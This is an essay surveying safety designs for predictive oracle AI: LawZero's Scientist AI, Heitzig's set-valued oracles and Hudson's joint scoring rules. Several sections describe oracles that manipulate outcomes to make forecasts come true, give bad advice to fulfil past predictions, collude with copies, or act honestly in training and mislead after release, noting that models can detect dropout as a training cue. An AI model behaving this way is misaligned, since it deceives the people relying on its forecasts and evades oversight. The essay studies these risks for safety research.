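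Suppose a bank trains an oracle on fifty years of company records. The oracle did not exist during those years, so its forecasts cannot have affected any of the firms. An oracle that ignores the effects of its forecasts and one that would exploit them therefore get the same score. The difference between them starts to matter when the bank publishes its first forecast, because a published forecast can affect the firms.

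### Two oracles with the same training score

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting, and consequence-aware if it takes that connection into account. A blind oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has only one best forecast, while an aware oracle may prefer whichever forecast makes the world easiest to predict. The essay presents blindness as ideal for safety because a blind oracle has no reason to push events in any direction. Teaching an oracle to push them in good directions would mean giving it human values, the problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

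But according to the essay, complete blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and the essay offers no training method that would make it more likely. A capable predictor learns that machines make forecasts and that people act on them. To stay blind, it must either never work out that it is one of those machines or be indifferent to the fact. Developers could try to keep this knowledge from it by censoring its training data or removing part of the trained network, but both are hard to do thoroughly and might make its forecasts worse.

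An easier approach, used in random erasure, is to train an oracle to predict a world in which nobody reads its answer. Such an oracle may still know that it is in the real world. The essay compares it to someone asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman in a fight, who knows the fight is fictional but may still choose the answer that impresses her friends.

Myopia, meaning that the oracle aims only for accuracy on the current question, is a weaker requirement than blindness. The essay calls it quite likely necessary for a safe oracle and possibly close to sufficient. One commenter thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default. The reply was that this is more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards myopia and no current test can confirm it. On old records, a myopic oracle scores the same as one that aims for the highest total accuracy over its lifetime. After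 release, the second oracle could try to raise its total by provoking a rapid stream of easy questions.

An oracle might also have a stake in how its past forecasts turn out. Suppose it predicts in January that a firm will fail, and in February the firm's owner asks it for advice. Bad advice would help the January forecast come true. The training records contain no such opportunity, so they cannot show whether the oracle would give bad advice for this reason.

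Even a myopic oracle could coordinate with copies of itself. If it expects identical copies to reason as it does, it may treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. It could then accept a slightly worse forecast today because today's question would be easier overall if every copy followed the same policy. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls this acausal influence because the oracle's answer does not cause the copies' answers.

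Training may favour an honest forecaster over a score-maximising one because the honest forecaster is simpler. Both have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also work out which report would score best, and on historical records that extra step never changes the report. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the related claim that predictors present the easiest "inner alignment" problem its authors know of, because prediction is such a simple objective. Inner alignment means getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. But nobody knows how strongly training favours simple systems of this kind, and inner alignment may still be hard for predictors.

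### Separating what is true from what people say

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by Bengio, wants to train an oracle that has no stake in its effects. Its Scientist AI is modelled on an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world and has no preference about what happens in it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares this attitude to gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is underneath. LawZero hopes to train a superintelligence that probably never develops preferences, whereas most earlier proposals assumed that a superintelligence already existed and tried to contain it.

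*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument. The paper calls a prediction honest if it reflects the evidence and is not chosen for its effects. An honest prediction can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the computer may be too slow to draw the right conclusion from them.

A language model can pick up people's aims along with their words, so LawZero would start by rewriting the training data as two kinds of record, factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. The system would then learn about the people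 who wrote such pages, however many there were, without learning that the Earth is flat.

Most records would be communication acts, so the system also has to learn to judge the claims in them. Suppose an analyst wrote that a bank was sound. She may have written this because the bank was sound, because she owned its shares, or because she had seen only last year's accounts. The system must always consider the truth of her claim as one possible reason she made it. Its owners can then ask whether the bank was sound, rather than what an analyst would write about it.

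Bengio and colleagues specify what this rewriting must achieve but don't give an algorithm that does it. They also have to assume that factual statements keep their ordinary meaning inside the trained system. Bengio (2025) named this assumption as a possible difficulty in a talk about the programme, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, when an audience member asked what might prove hardest. He had arguments that meanings should not drift, but could not completely rule out that they would.

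For example, "the bank is sound" might come to mean "well-informed people would call the bank sound". The two meanings agree whenever well-informed people are right, so most checks would not tell them apart. They differ when everyone is wrong about the bank, which is when an oracle would be most useful. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fit badly with all the measurements, paraphrases and contradictions in the data, but they present this as a premise that still needs testing.

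### The Predictor, the Scaffold and the Guardrail

The trained part of the system is the Predictor, written Q. Given a context x and a statement y, it outputs a probability Q(y | x). Its target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the set of n training records and P₀ is the prior, a broad starting view of how the world might work. Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from updating the prior on all the records. Nobody can calculate it exactly for questions this general, so training adjusts Q to reduce a loss J that reaches zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question.

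A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help with a question, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest the steps of a proof. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer does not have to be neutral, because the Predictor checks what it proposes. Computer scientists have long studied similar arrangements, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier gets help from a powerful but untrusted prover.

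The Predictor does not decide what to publish. Ordinary program code called the Scaffold puts questions to it and decides which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a Guardrail, which estimates how likely a specified harm H is if the answer comes out and if it does not. The Scaffold withholds the answer if

log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it ≥ α,

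where α is a threshold that the owners choose. (The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

Suppose the harm is a run on a bank and α is 1. An answer that would raise the chance of a run from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would add about 2.3 to the log-odds, so the Scaffold would withhold it. But an answer that would raise the chance from 50 to 70 per cent would add only 0.85 and would pass. The owners would need a lower threshold to stop it. Small increases can accumulate. Ten answers that each added 0.9 would all pass, but together they would raise the risk from one in a thousand to 89 per cent.

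Bengio and colleagues recognise that risk can accumulate across answers, and set a separate limit, A_safe, on the extra risk from the whole series of published answers. They have to assume that an honest Predictor behind the Guardrail would stay within this limit, because the rule for single answers does not guarantee it.

The Scaffold takes consequences into account, so the complete system can have goals even if the Predictor has none. LawZero aims to keep those goals in code that people can read and audit. People must also decide, without help from the mathematics, what counts as harm.

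### Asking what each answer would cause

Readers can react to a Predictor's answers even when it is honest. A 2025 version of the proposal handled this with questions about a world in which the answer has no effect, much as a counterfactual oracle does. The 2026 design instead uses questions about what would happen if the system published a particular number.

In the example of the failing firm, a published forecast of p makes the firm fail with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The Scaffold can ask the Predictor for the chance of failure if it publishes 0.3, and an accurate Predictor replies 0.45. For a published 1.0 it replies 0.8, and for 0.6 it replies 0.6. The Scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

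q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q)),

so it publishes 0.6, the self-consistent forecast. If several numbers satisfy the equation, the Scaffold has to choose among them by criteria that people have written down and audited.

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means that something sets the answer to q from outside. Observing an honest oracle's forecast of 0.9 gives you evidence that the firm was already in trouble, since the oracle presumably had grounds for it. But if someone sets the forecast to 0.9, you learn nothing about the firm's past accounts, though suppliers may still panic. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that a "do" in the question change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future.

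This arrangement removes the reward for exaggerating that would lead an ordinary oracle to publish 1.0. The Predictor only has to predict accurately what would follow from each possible answer, and its training score does not depend on which answer the Scaffold releases.

Getting those replies right is difficult. If the Scaffold publishes 0.6, nobody observes what would have happened after 0.3 or 1.0. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. One suggestion is to set up small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and add the results to the training data. That should teach the Predictor how predictions affect outcomes in general, but it may not teach it how frightened depositors behave.

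### What consequence-invariance requires

The design's central rule is that no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what publishing its answers did, would do or ought to do. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning from outcomes, as well as less obvious feedback, such as saving ten versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts did best after release. Bengio and colleagues call training that follows this rule "consequence-invariant".

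The Predictor can still learn about consequences under the rule. Suppose the evidence implies a 40 per cent chance of a bank run after a certain announcement, and the Predictor gives an estimate of 5 per cent. The rule allows training to correct the Predictor for contradicting the evidence, but not for causing the run.

They also define the property mathematically. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. An example is exchanging heads and tails on all fair coins tossed after today. Write σQ for the Predictor that treats the rearranged futures as Q treats the original ones. A training loss is consequence-invariant if

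J(σQ) = J(Q)

for every such σ, and the training updates must have the same symmetry. If developers secretly rewarded Predictors for making a coin land heads, exchanging heads and tails would change the reward and break the equation.

In a simple example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. A Predictor that treats left and right as mirror images cannot draw the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to draw it equally towards −5. But it could still draw the marker towards 0, which stays in place when left and right are swapped, a limit that Bengio and colleagues note. It could also push the marker away from 0 in whichever direction it had already moved. An oracle that prefers predictable outcomes, whether good or bad, has a roughly symmetrical preference of this kind. Mirror symmetry alone would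 not exclude that preference, though the ban on rewarding consequences would still apply to the oracle's training.

The Bayesian posterior has been proved to be consequence-invariant. There is also a less formal argument that a loss which rewards particular outcomes cannot be consequence-invariant. The exact relationship between the mathematical definition and the plain rule is left for future work.

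### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training starts from a random network, which is too incoherent to pursue anything, and moves towards an honest posterior. The remaining worry is that it might produce something dangerous on the way, or stop before it reaches the target. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind the Guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with publishing nothing. They then bound the probability that training has produced such a Predictor at any given step:

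P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two factors, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the honest target. Before any training, some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

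Before training, the dangerous fraction of any band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper bound.

To use invented numbers, if one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common, the bound is one in a billion. If training makes them up to a trillion times more common, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem is useful only if the initial fraction of dangerous Predictors and the factor by which training can multiply it are both small enough.

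The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Bengio illustrates this with Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

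Bengio and colleagues call that figure illustrative and point out that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A Predictor that wrongly believes flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one belief. If one Predictor in a hundred held it, one in a hundred would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if dangerous errors barely affected the loss.

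The paper argues that C_bad should be small because training receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous. Training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident, if something it does respond to, such as accuracy or coherence, correlated with danger.

Neither factor can be calculated in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Drawing random networks would not help much, because a random network almost never predicts well and people would use the accurate Predictors. The paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. No published experiment seems to have tested the bound.

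The main parts of the argument have different standing.

| Part of the argument | Standing |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian target is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
| R_shell is very small | Argued, for harms that need many coordinated errors |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of any signal about consequences |
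| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Argued, needs testing |
| An honest Predictor's published answers are safe taken together | Assumed |
| A working method for separating claims from facts | Not yet specified |
| Accurate replies about what each possible answer would cause | Open |

The condition about coordinated errors matters a great deal for oracles because one wrong answer can cause harm. A single false forecast could start a bank run, for example. The argument for a small R_shell does not cover such harms, so readers have to rely on the Predictor and the Guardrail being accurate about that particular question.

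By design, the argument excludes several other dangers: deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, attacks through crafted questions, and groups of Predictors that influence one another. It also measures risk by the honest posterior, not by the truth, so the posterior may assign a low risk to an unsafe answer if the data contain no evidence of the hazard.

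### Hidden optimisers

The most direct reason to doubt that C_bad is small is that training for accuracy may favour goal-seeking systems. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes the argument that the model which best predicts hard data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses what to do by its expected results, because such systems are general and generality helps with very hard problems. A network might then predict well because doing so serves some other aim. If many accurate Predictors were like this, training for accuracy would make dangerous ones more common even if no one rewarded them for their effects.

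Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimiser would have to get many safety questions wrong to cause harm. Those errors would raise its loss and would have to be consistent with its explanations for other answers. They conclude that it would be one of the rare, coordinated Predictors that the bound already covers. This fairly describes what such a system would have to do, but it does not show how common such systems are among accurate Predictors, which is the point in dispute.

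A hidden optimiser could also keep its loss low by answering honestly during training and misleading people only after release, if it could tell training from use. In a LawZero experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models while the models processed a chosen sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, random noise and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Developers have used dropout during training, so a model might be able to use it as a sign that it is being trained. The experiment did not find a model using this cue to behave differently, but the results make it harder to assume that training and use look the same to a model.

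### Knowledge the Predictor does not report

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of getting a system to reveal information that it has but leaves out of its answers. Bengio says that his approach does not fully solve ELK but does enough for safety. He treats the Predictor as labeling statements true, false or unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust its "true" and "false" labels when its confidence is high, though it may label a statement "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer.

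This asymmetry suits a Guardrail, which can block anything it is unsure about. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio would ask about probabilities instead. The statement "the evidence gives a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 that the bank will fail" is already true or false, even though whether the bank will fail is not yet settled.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training, so a real Predictor can be confidently wrong about rare questions. Bengio and colleagues also accept that it might never express some of its internal knowledge in words. Withheld knowledge can mislead someone who is not using the system as a Guardrail. For example, a city treasurer who learns that her bank has bad loans, but gets "unknown" when she asks about a guarantee on its deposits, may move the city's money needlessly.

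### Retraining on a world that earlier answers have shaped

The bound applies to a single training run on a fixed set of records. The Predictor's answers cannot change those records, because it did not exist when people collected them. But its owners will eventually want a newer version, trained on records of a world that the old version's answers influenced. Bengio and colleagues allow this, provided that the new records enter as ordinary observations in a separate run.

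This is safer than rewarding a Predictor for forecasts that came true. If the records include what the old version published, the new one can learn how suppliers react to forecasts and separate that effect from a firm's underlying health. That becomes much harder when the influence is indirect. Suppose a journalist reads the forecast and writes a gloomy article that doesn't mention it, and suppliers react to the article. If the firm then fails, its failure looks like evidence that firms of this type are weak.

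Some of the missing evidence may never appear. The hypothetical hospital stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, so its new records don't show how the treatment affects them. LawZero's rule keeps all the older records in the enlarged dataset, so the new Predictor could still learn that the treatment helped. For a new disease, however, doctors might follow the Predictor's advice from the beginning, leaving no older records from which to correct it.

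Selection can also happen between runs. LawZero can forbid its engineers from choosing a version by its record after release, but it can't stop hospitals and banks from buying whichever predictor was most accurate last year. Buyers could therefore select predictors by that record even if every training run followed the rule.

### Doubts about competitiveness and timing

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if that is right for two Predictors trained on the same records, a rival system might be more useful because it can collect better records.

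One outside critic of the earlier version of the proposal argued that the best way to do science is to seek out information actively, so a team that forbids its system to do this will always be behind laboratories that let theirs explore. He also doubted that a system could learn what causes what just by observing. If people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may have helped, or healthier people may have been more likely to take it. An experiment can usually show which explanation is right, but a system that never acts cannot run one.

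The second point is too strong as a general objection. The records would include many past experiments, and another commenter pointed out that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. But those sources don't help when nobody has run the relevant experiment. If two theories fit the existing data equally well, the Scientist AI averages their predictions and has no drive to find out which is right.

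Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor can stay passive while the Scaffold, or a person, searches databases, runs programs and gathers information for it. A trained component could even choose which tools to use, as long as its training rewarded it for reducing the Predictor's error and not for its effects on the world. They also argue that the rewritten data keep all the information found in ordinary text, so in principle the Predictor could match a language model trained with the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. Their safety argument does not cover the agents that would do the searching, so their answer depends on a part of the programme they have yet to work out.

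The critic also worried about what would happen if the system worked. An honest system asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that involves building an autonomous AI to do the research. LawZero would rely on the Guardrail to withhold such an answer, which works only if the Predictor identifies the danger and the owners have included it in their definition of harm.

Bengio and colleagues would not build the Scientist AI from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. Timing is a problem, since LawZero would have to train a very large system from scratch, on data it doesn't yet have a finished method for preparing, while other companies continue to release more capable agents. In the nearer term, LawZero plans to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what those agents propose to do. The team also suggests adapting existing language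 models to its rewritten data and training objective, to see whether they become safer and reason more accurately. An adapted model could be ready much sooner, but it might keep the habits of persuasion and self-protection it learned from human text.

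## Removing the choice among self-fulfilling answers

Even an oracle with no stake in its effects needs some way to choose when several answers would each come true if published. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig argues that designers should remove this choice but not the oracle's influence, since people consult oracles in order to be influenced. He proposes a rule, fixed in advance, that permits only one answer.

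### Answering with a set

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Let f(C) be the probability of the event once people have read the set C. If the oracle publishes nothing, C is the empty set ∅, and f(∅) is the baseline probability.

Requiring f(C) to lie inside C, so that the answer is still right after people react to it, is too weak. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always passes but gives the reader no information. In the start-up example, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass, so the oracle still has to choose. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who hears "between 0.3 and 0.7" may settle on 0.7 and act on that.

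Heitzig therefore requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where C′ stands for any narrower reading of the answer, including the empty one. Whichever narrower reading people adopt, the resulting probability must be in C, and C may contain only probabilities that come about in this way.

Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle must report the smallest. To show that a smallest one exists, let F(C) be the set of all probabilities that narrower readings of C would produce. A larger C allows more readings, so enlarging C never removes a probability from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem applies to any rule with this property on a collection of sets like this one. It guarantees that some set satisfies F(C) = C and is contained in every other set that does.

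The theorem does not require readers to react smoothly, so it covers cases in which no single forecast can be correct. In the school example, a student finishes with probability 0.7 if the forecast is below 0.6, because counsellors then help, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. Suppose the counsellors don't help if they get no forecast. The answer must contain the baseline, 0.5. It must also contain 0.7, because a counsellor who reads only "0.5" will help. If the counsellors respond to the pair by either helping or not helping, no other value can arise, so the oracle reports "0.5 or 0.7".

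### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The failing firm has a baseline failure probability of 0.3, and publishing a forecast of p changes this to 0.3 + 0.5p. The answer must contain 0.3. A reader might take 0.3 as the forecast, which would raise the risk to 0.45, so the answer must contain 0.45 too. A reader who picks 0.45 raises the risk to 0.525, and so on. Repeated retraining produced the same sequence, which approaches 0.6 without reaching it. Heitzig allows only sets that include the limits of such sequences, so the answer must also contain 0.6.

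A list of infinitely many separate numbers is awkward to publish, so he also considers oracles that may report only intervals. He proves that the smallest answer is then the interval between the baseline a and the number that the sequence

a, R(a), R(R(a)), …

approaches, where R(p) is the probability after a single published forecast p. For the firm, this is 0.3 to 0.6. The lower end is what a counterfactual oracle would report and the upper end is the self-consistent forecast, so the reader learns both.

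If a reader adopts any number from this interval, the firm's probability of failure ends up between 0.45 and 0.6, which is also within the interval. No way of reading the answer leads to a probability of 0.4, which is included only because an interval can't have gaps. A lender who would withdraw at a risk above 50 per cent can't tell from the answer whether to withdraw.

The proof assumes that R is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. It also assumes that the reaction to an announced range always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the single values in that range. The second assumption could fail if uncertainty itself alarms people, for example if suppliers find "30 to 60 per cent" more frightening than "60 per cent".

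If R falls as the forecast rises, a smallest interval still exists but may be too wide to be informative. In the traffic example, a forecast of p makes the chance of a jam 0.9 − 0.8p. Suppose the chance is 0.9 when drivers hear no forecast. The interval must contain 0.9 and also 0.18, the chance if drivers believe a forecast of 0.9. The smallest interval that works is 0.18 to 0.9, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been exactly right.

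### Equilibria that the rule misses

In Heitzig's start-up example, the forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, and the baseline is 0.4. He assumes that a founder who is given a set of forecasts responds to the middle of the range, but that ambiguity unsettles her, and a wider range moves her chance of success closer to 0.4.

Under this assumption, the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values between 0.26 and 0.40. It contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The search starts from the baseline, which is below 0.8, so each step leads downwards and the search never reaches the more hopeful forecasts.

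Under Heitzig's alternative rule, the oracle reports the smallest set that meets his condition and also contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the start-up, this is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. The rule treats the three forecasts alike, but a founder learns very little from such a wide interval.

The founder's chance of success depends on which of the two rules is used. By Heitzig's formula, it is about 0.22 after she hears the smallest set and 0.41 after she hears the even-handed one. This difference is controlled by whoever picks the rule, not by the oracle. Heitzig calls the choice of rule a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better.

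He also rejects another rule that seems natural, which is to report the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable equilibrium. Suppose the start-up's baseline were 0.6. The nearest stable equilibrium is 0.9, so the oracle would announce 0.6 to 0.9. But a founder who read this as 0.6 would have a 0.54 chance of success, which is outside the interval, and further readings of the same kind would lower the chance towards 0.1.

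Neither of Heitzig's rules considers which outcome is better for people. Suppose the bank in the newspaper example has a 0.65 chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The interval rule gives 0.65 to 0.9, although a forecast of 0.1 would also have come true and would have spared most depositors. Heitzig offers his rule as a way for the Scaffold designed by Bengio and colleagues to choose among self-consistent answers. He notes that one of the criteria they suggest is a lower predicted probability of harm, which would favour 0.1. This criterion seems much better for the depositors, but people would have to define harm, and the system would be steering events on purpose.

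### What the rule depends on

To calculate the answer, the oracle needs an estimate of f(C) for every set it considers, including many it will never publish. A set of ten numbers has 1,024 subsets. When its assumptions hold, the interval result avoids most of this work because the oracle only has to follow one sequence of numbers. Heitzig also shows that rounding answers outwards, for example to two decimal places, makes the search finish in a limited number of steps.

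Getting the estimates right is harder because, as with the Scientist AI, nobody observes how people would have reacted to an unpublished answer. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

Small errors in these estimates can change the answer a lot. With the start-up's reaction function and readers who meet the two assumptions, a baseline of 0.79 gives the answer 0.1 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.9. An oracle that cannot choose its answer could therefore still steer the founder by shifting an estimate by two percentage points. Heitzig's protection against this resembles the split between Predictor and Scaffold. A trained network estimates reactions, ordinary code searches for the smallest set, and training never rewards the network for the search's result.

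The paper contains proofs and a worked example, but no experiments. Nobody seems to have tested the method with a trained system, or measured how people react to a range of probabilities when their reaction determines the outcome.

### Scoring oracles against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead proposes making oracles compete. A decision-maker asks two or more oracles what would happen under each action she could take, and then acts. A forecast affects the outcome only through her action, so a forecast that already assumes a particular action can't affect its own accuracy, though it can still influence which action she takes.

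In the published version of the paper, Hudson (2025) illustrates this with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. An oracle that gives one forecast per patient and minimises its expected Brier loss will forecast exactly 70 per cent. The patient then gets no extra care, the risk stays at 90 per cent, and the expected loss is 0.13. Any higher forecast would lead to extra care and an expected loss above 0.41.

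Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't solve this. If the oracle answers honestly, the doctors provide the care and the oracle's expected loss is 0.16. If it falsely forecasts that 95 per cent of patients will die even with extra care, the doctors withhold the care, so that forecast is never tested. The oracle is then scored only on its honest forecast that 90 per cent will die without the care, which has an expected loss of 0.09.

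Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this when there is a single forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to say which outcomes are good. Rewarding the forecaster for how good the outcome is would instead require them to write down what they value.

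Hudson's solution is to give each oracle its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, counting only forecasts for the action that the decision-maker took. With two oracles and Brier loss, each one's score is the other's loss minus its own. If the true probability is R and the oracles forecast x and y, the oracle that said x expects

(y − R)² − (x − R)².

The floor R(1 − R) appears in both losses and cancels. An oracle that made the outcome more predictable would lower its rival's loss by as much as its own.

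The theorem assumes that all the oracles know the true probabilities and that the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast she has received for it. In every equilibrium (where no oracle can gain by changing its own forecasts), she takes the action she would have chosen if she had known those probabilities, and every oracle is honest about that action.

If both of the hospital's oracles falsely predict that 95 per cent of patients given extra care will die, each scores zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the doctors provide the care, and that oracle expects to score 0.75², or about 0.56, while its rival loses the same amount. The shared false prediction is therefore not an equilibrium.

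Doctors may be reluctant to believe the most hopeful forecast when another oracle contradicts it. With two oracles, doctors can average the forecasts instead, provided their preferences meet a standard condition that all expected-utility maximisers satisfy. With three or more oracles, a single honest one may not move the average enough to offset the others' forecasts.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this for all preferences only if it sets the oracles against each other in this way. Incentives to be honest about actions are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and developers would have to build them in.

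The list of actions has to be detailed. If someone choosing where to have lunch asks about restaurants but not dishes, an oracle could predict that she won't enjoy the meal, which might lead her to order something cheap that she doesn't enjoy. Detailed lists get long, but she can repeatedly split hers in half and ask what would happen if she continued with each half. About ten such comparisons are enough for a thousand actions.

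### A small test of competition

Hudson tested the method in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with favorable forecasts. Training accounted for how each forecast would influence the decision-maker's choice, which made manipulation easy to learn.

Models trained on their own accuracy became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they had led her towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy increased both for the action she took and across all eight, and her results kept improving.

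In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train them to stop. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model reduced manipulation faster and by more than removing the reward for influencing her choice. Competition between identical versions worked about as well as removing that reward. The advantage of different versions over identical ones was not statistically significant.

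These results suggest that ordinary training can produce the honest behaviour that the theorem describes, at least in a tiny world. The models could not plan, write persuasive explanations or recognise that they were competing with a copy.

### Two oracles and the failing firm

Hudson's theorem concerns a decision-maker with a list of actions, but the same scoring can also help when an oracle forecasts an event directly. Suppose two oracles publish forecasts x and y for the failing firm, and suppliers and lenders follow the average. The firm then fails with probability

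R = 0.3 + 0.25(x + y).

If each oracle's score is the other's Brier loss minus its own, the oracle that says x expects

(y − R)² − (x − R)² = ½[(y − 0.6)² − (x − 0.6)²].

The oracle that reports x cannot affect the term with y, so its best report is x = 0.6, whatever the other oracle reports. The same is true of the other oracle, so both report 0.6. The firm then fails with probability 0.6, and both forecasts are correct. A single oracle scored by Brier loss would have reported 1.0.

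However, an oracle that reports 0.6 is not always being honest. If its rival reports 1.0, readers act on the average, 0.8, and the firm fails with probability 0.7. The oracle predicts this but still does best by reporting 0.6, which earns it 0.08, while reporting 0.7 would earn it 0.075.

The result also depends on how strongly readers react. If the reaction function has slope s, the factor ½ in the formula becomes 1 − s. If s is greater than 1, this factor is negative, and each oracle gains by being further than its rival from the self-consistent forecast p*.

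The start-up's reaction function is that steep around 0.8. Suppose both oracles forecast a 0.9 chance of success, which would prove correct, and investors follow the average forecast. If one oracle switches to 0.3, the average drops to 0.6 and the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.54. The 0.3 forecast is now closer to the truth than the rival's 0.9, so the oracle that switched gains about 0.07. If both forecast 0.1, neither can gain by changing, so competition favours the lower forecast in this case.

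Publishing only one forecast avoids this problem. Suppose one oracle publishes a forecast x, and a rival sees it and then makes a secret forecast. The rival will report R(x), the true probability once x is public, so the first oracle's expected score is −(x − R(x))². It does best with a self-consistent forecast, however steep the reaction function is. But 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all score exactly zero, so any slight preference among them can determine which one the oracle publishes, and therefore what happens to the founder.

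The same freedom remains if designers find a way to score a single oracle on its error alone, without the floor. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring forecasts with an unbiased estimate of their error, one that is correct on average. Suppose, for illustration, that an oracle publishes the same forecast p for two similar firms that fail independently, each with probability R. Its makers could record the outcomes X₁ and X₂ as 1 for failure and 0 for survival, and use (p − X₁)(p − X₂) as the loss. On average this equals (p − R)², so the oracle gains nothing from making failure more predictable. But this loss needs two outcomes for each forecast, and many important forecasts concern events that happen only once, such as the collapse of a particular bank.

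### Unequal knowledge and collusion

Hudson's proof assumes that competing oracles have the same information. Suppose one of the hospital's two oracles has no information and always forecasts 50 per cent. Its Brier loss is 0.25 whatever happens, so the better-informed oracle scores 0.25 minus its own loss and has the same incentives as a single oracle. Suppose also that the doctors average the two forecasts. If the better-informed oracle forecasts honestly, the doctors provide extra care and it scores 0.09. If it instead forecasts that 95 per cent of patients die with extra care, the average makes extra care look slightly worse than going without it, so the doctors withhold it and the oracle scores 0.16.

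Hudson's experiments created disagreement by randomly switching off parts of a single model. This is a mild test, since both forecasts came from the same training. Two copies of one oracle would have equal knowledge, but each may expect the other to reason identically. Matching forecasts always score zero, so a copy that believes the other will match whatever forecast it gives has no incentive to be honest or to lie.

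Two oracles that care only about their scores cannot both gain by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. With three or more, a group can work together, which may even help keep the oracles honest. Hudson proves that oracles are honest about the best action if the decision-maker averages their forecasts and groups of them can cooperate. If a lie is about to make her take the wrong action, all the oracles except one can correct it together and raise their scores at the liar's expense.

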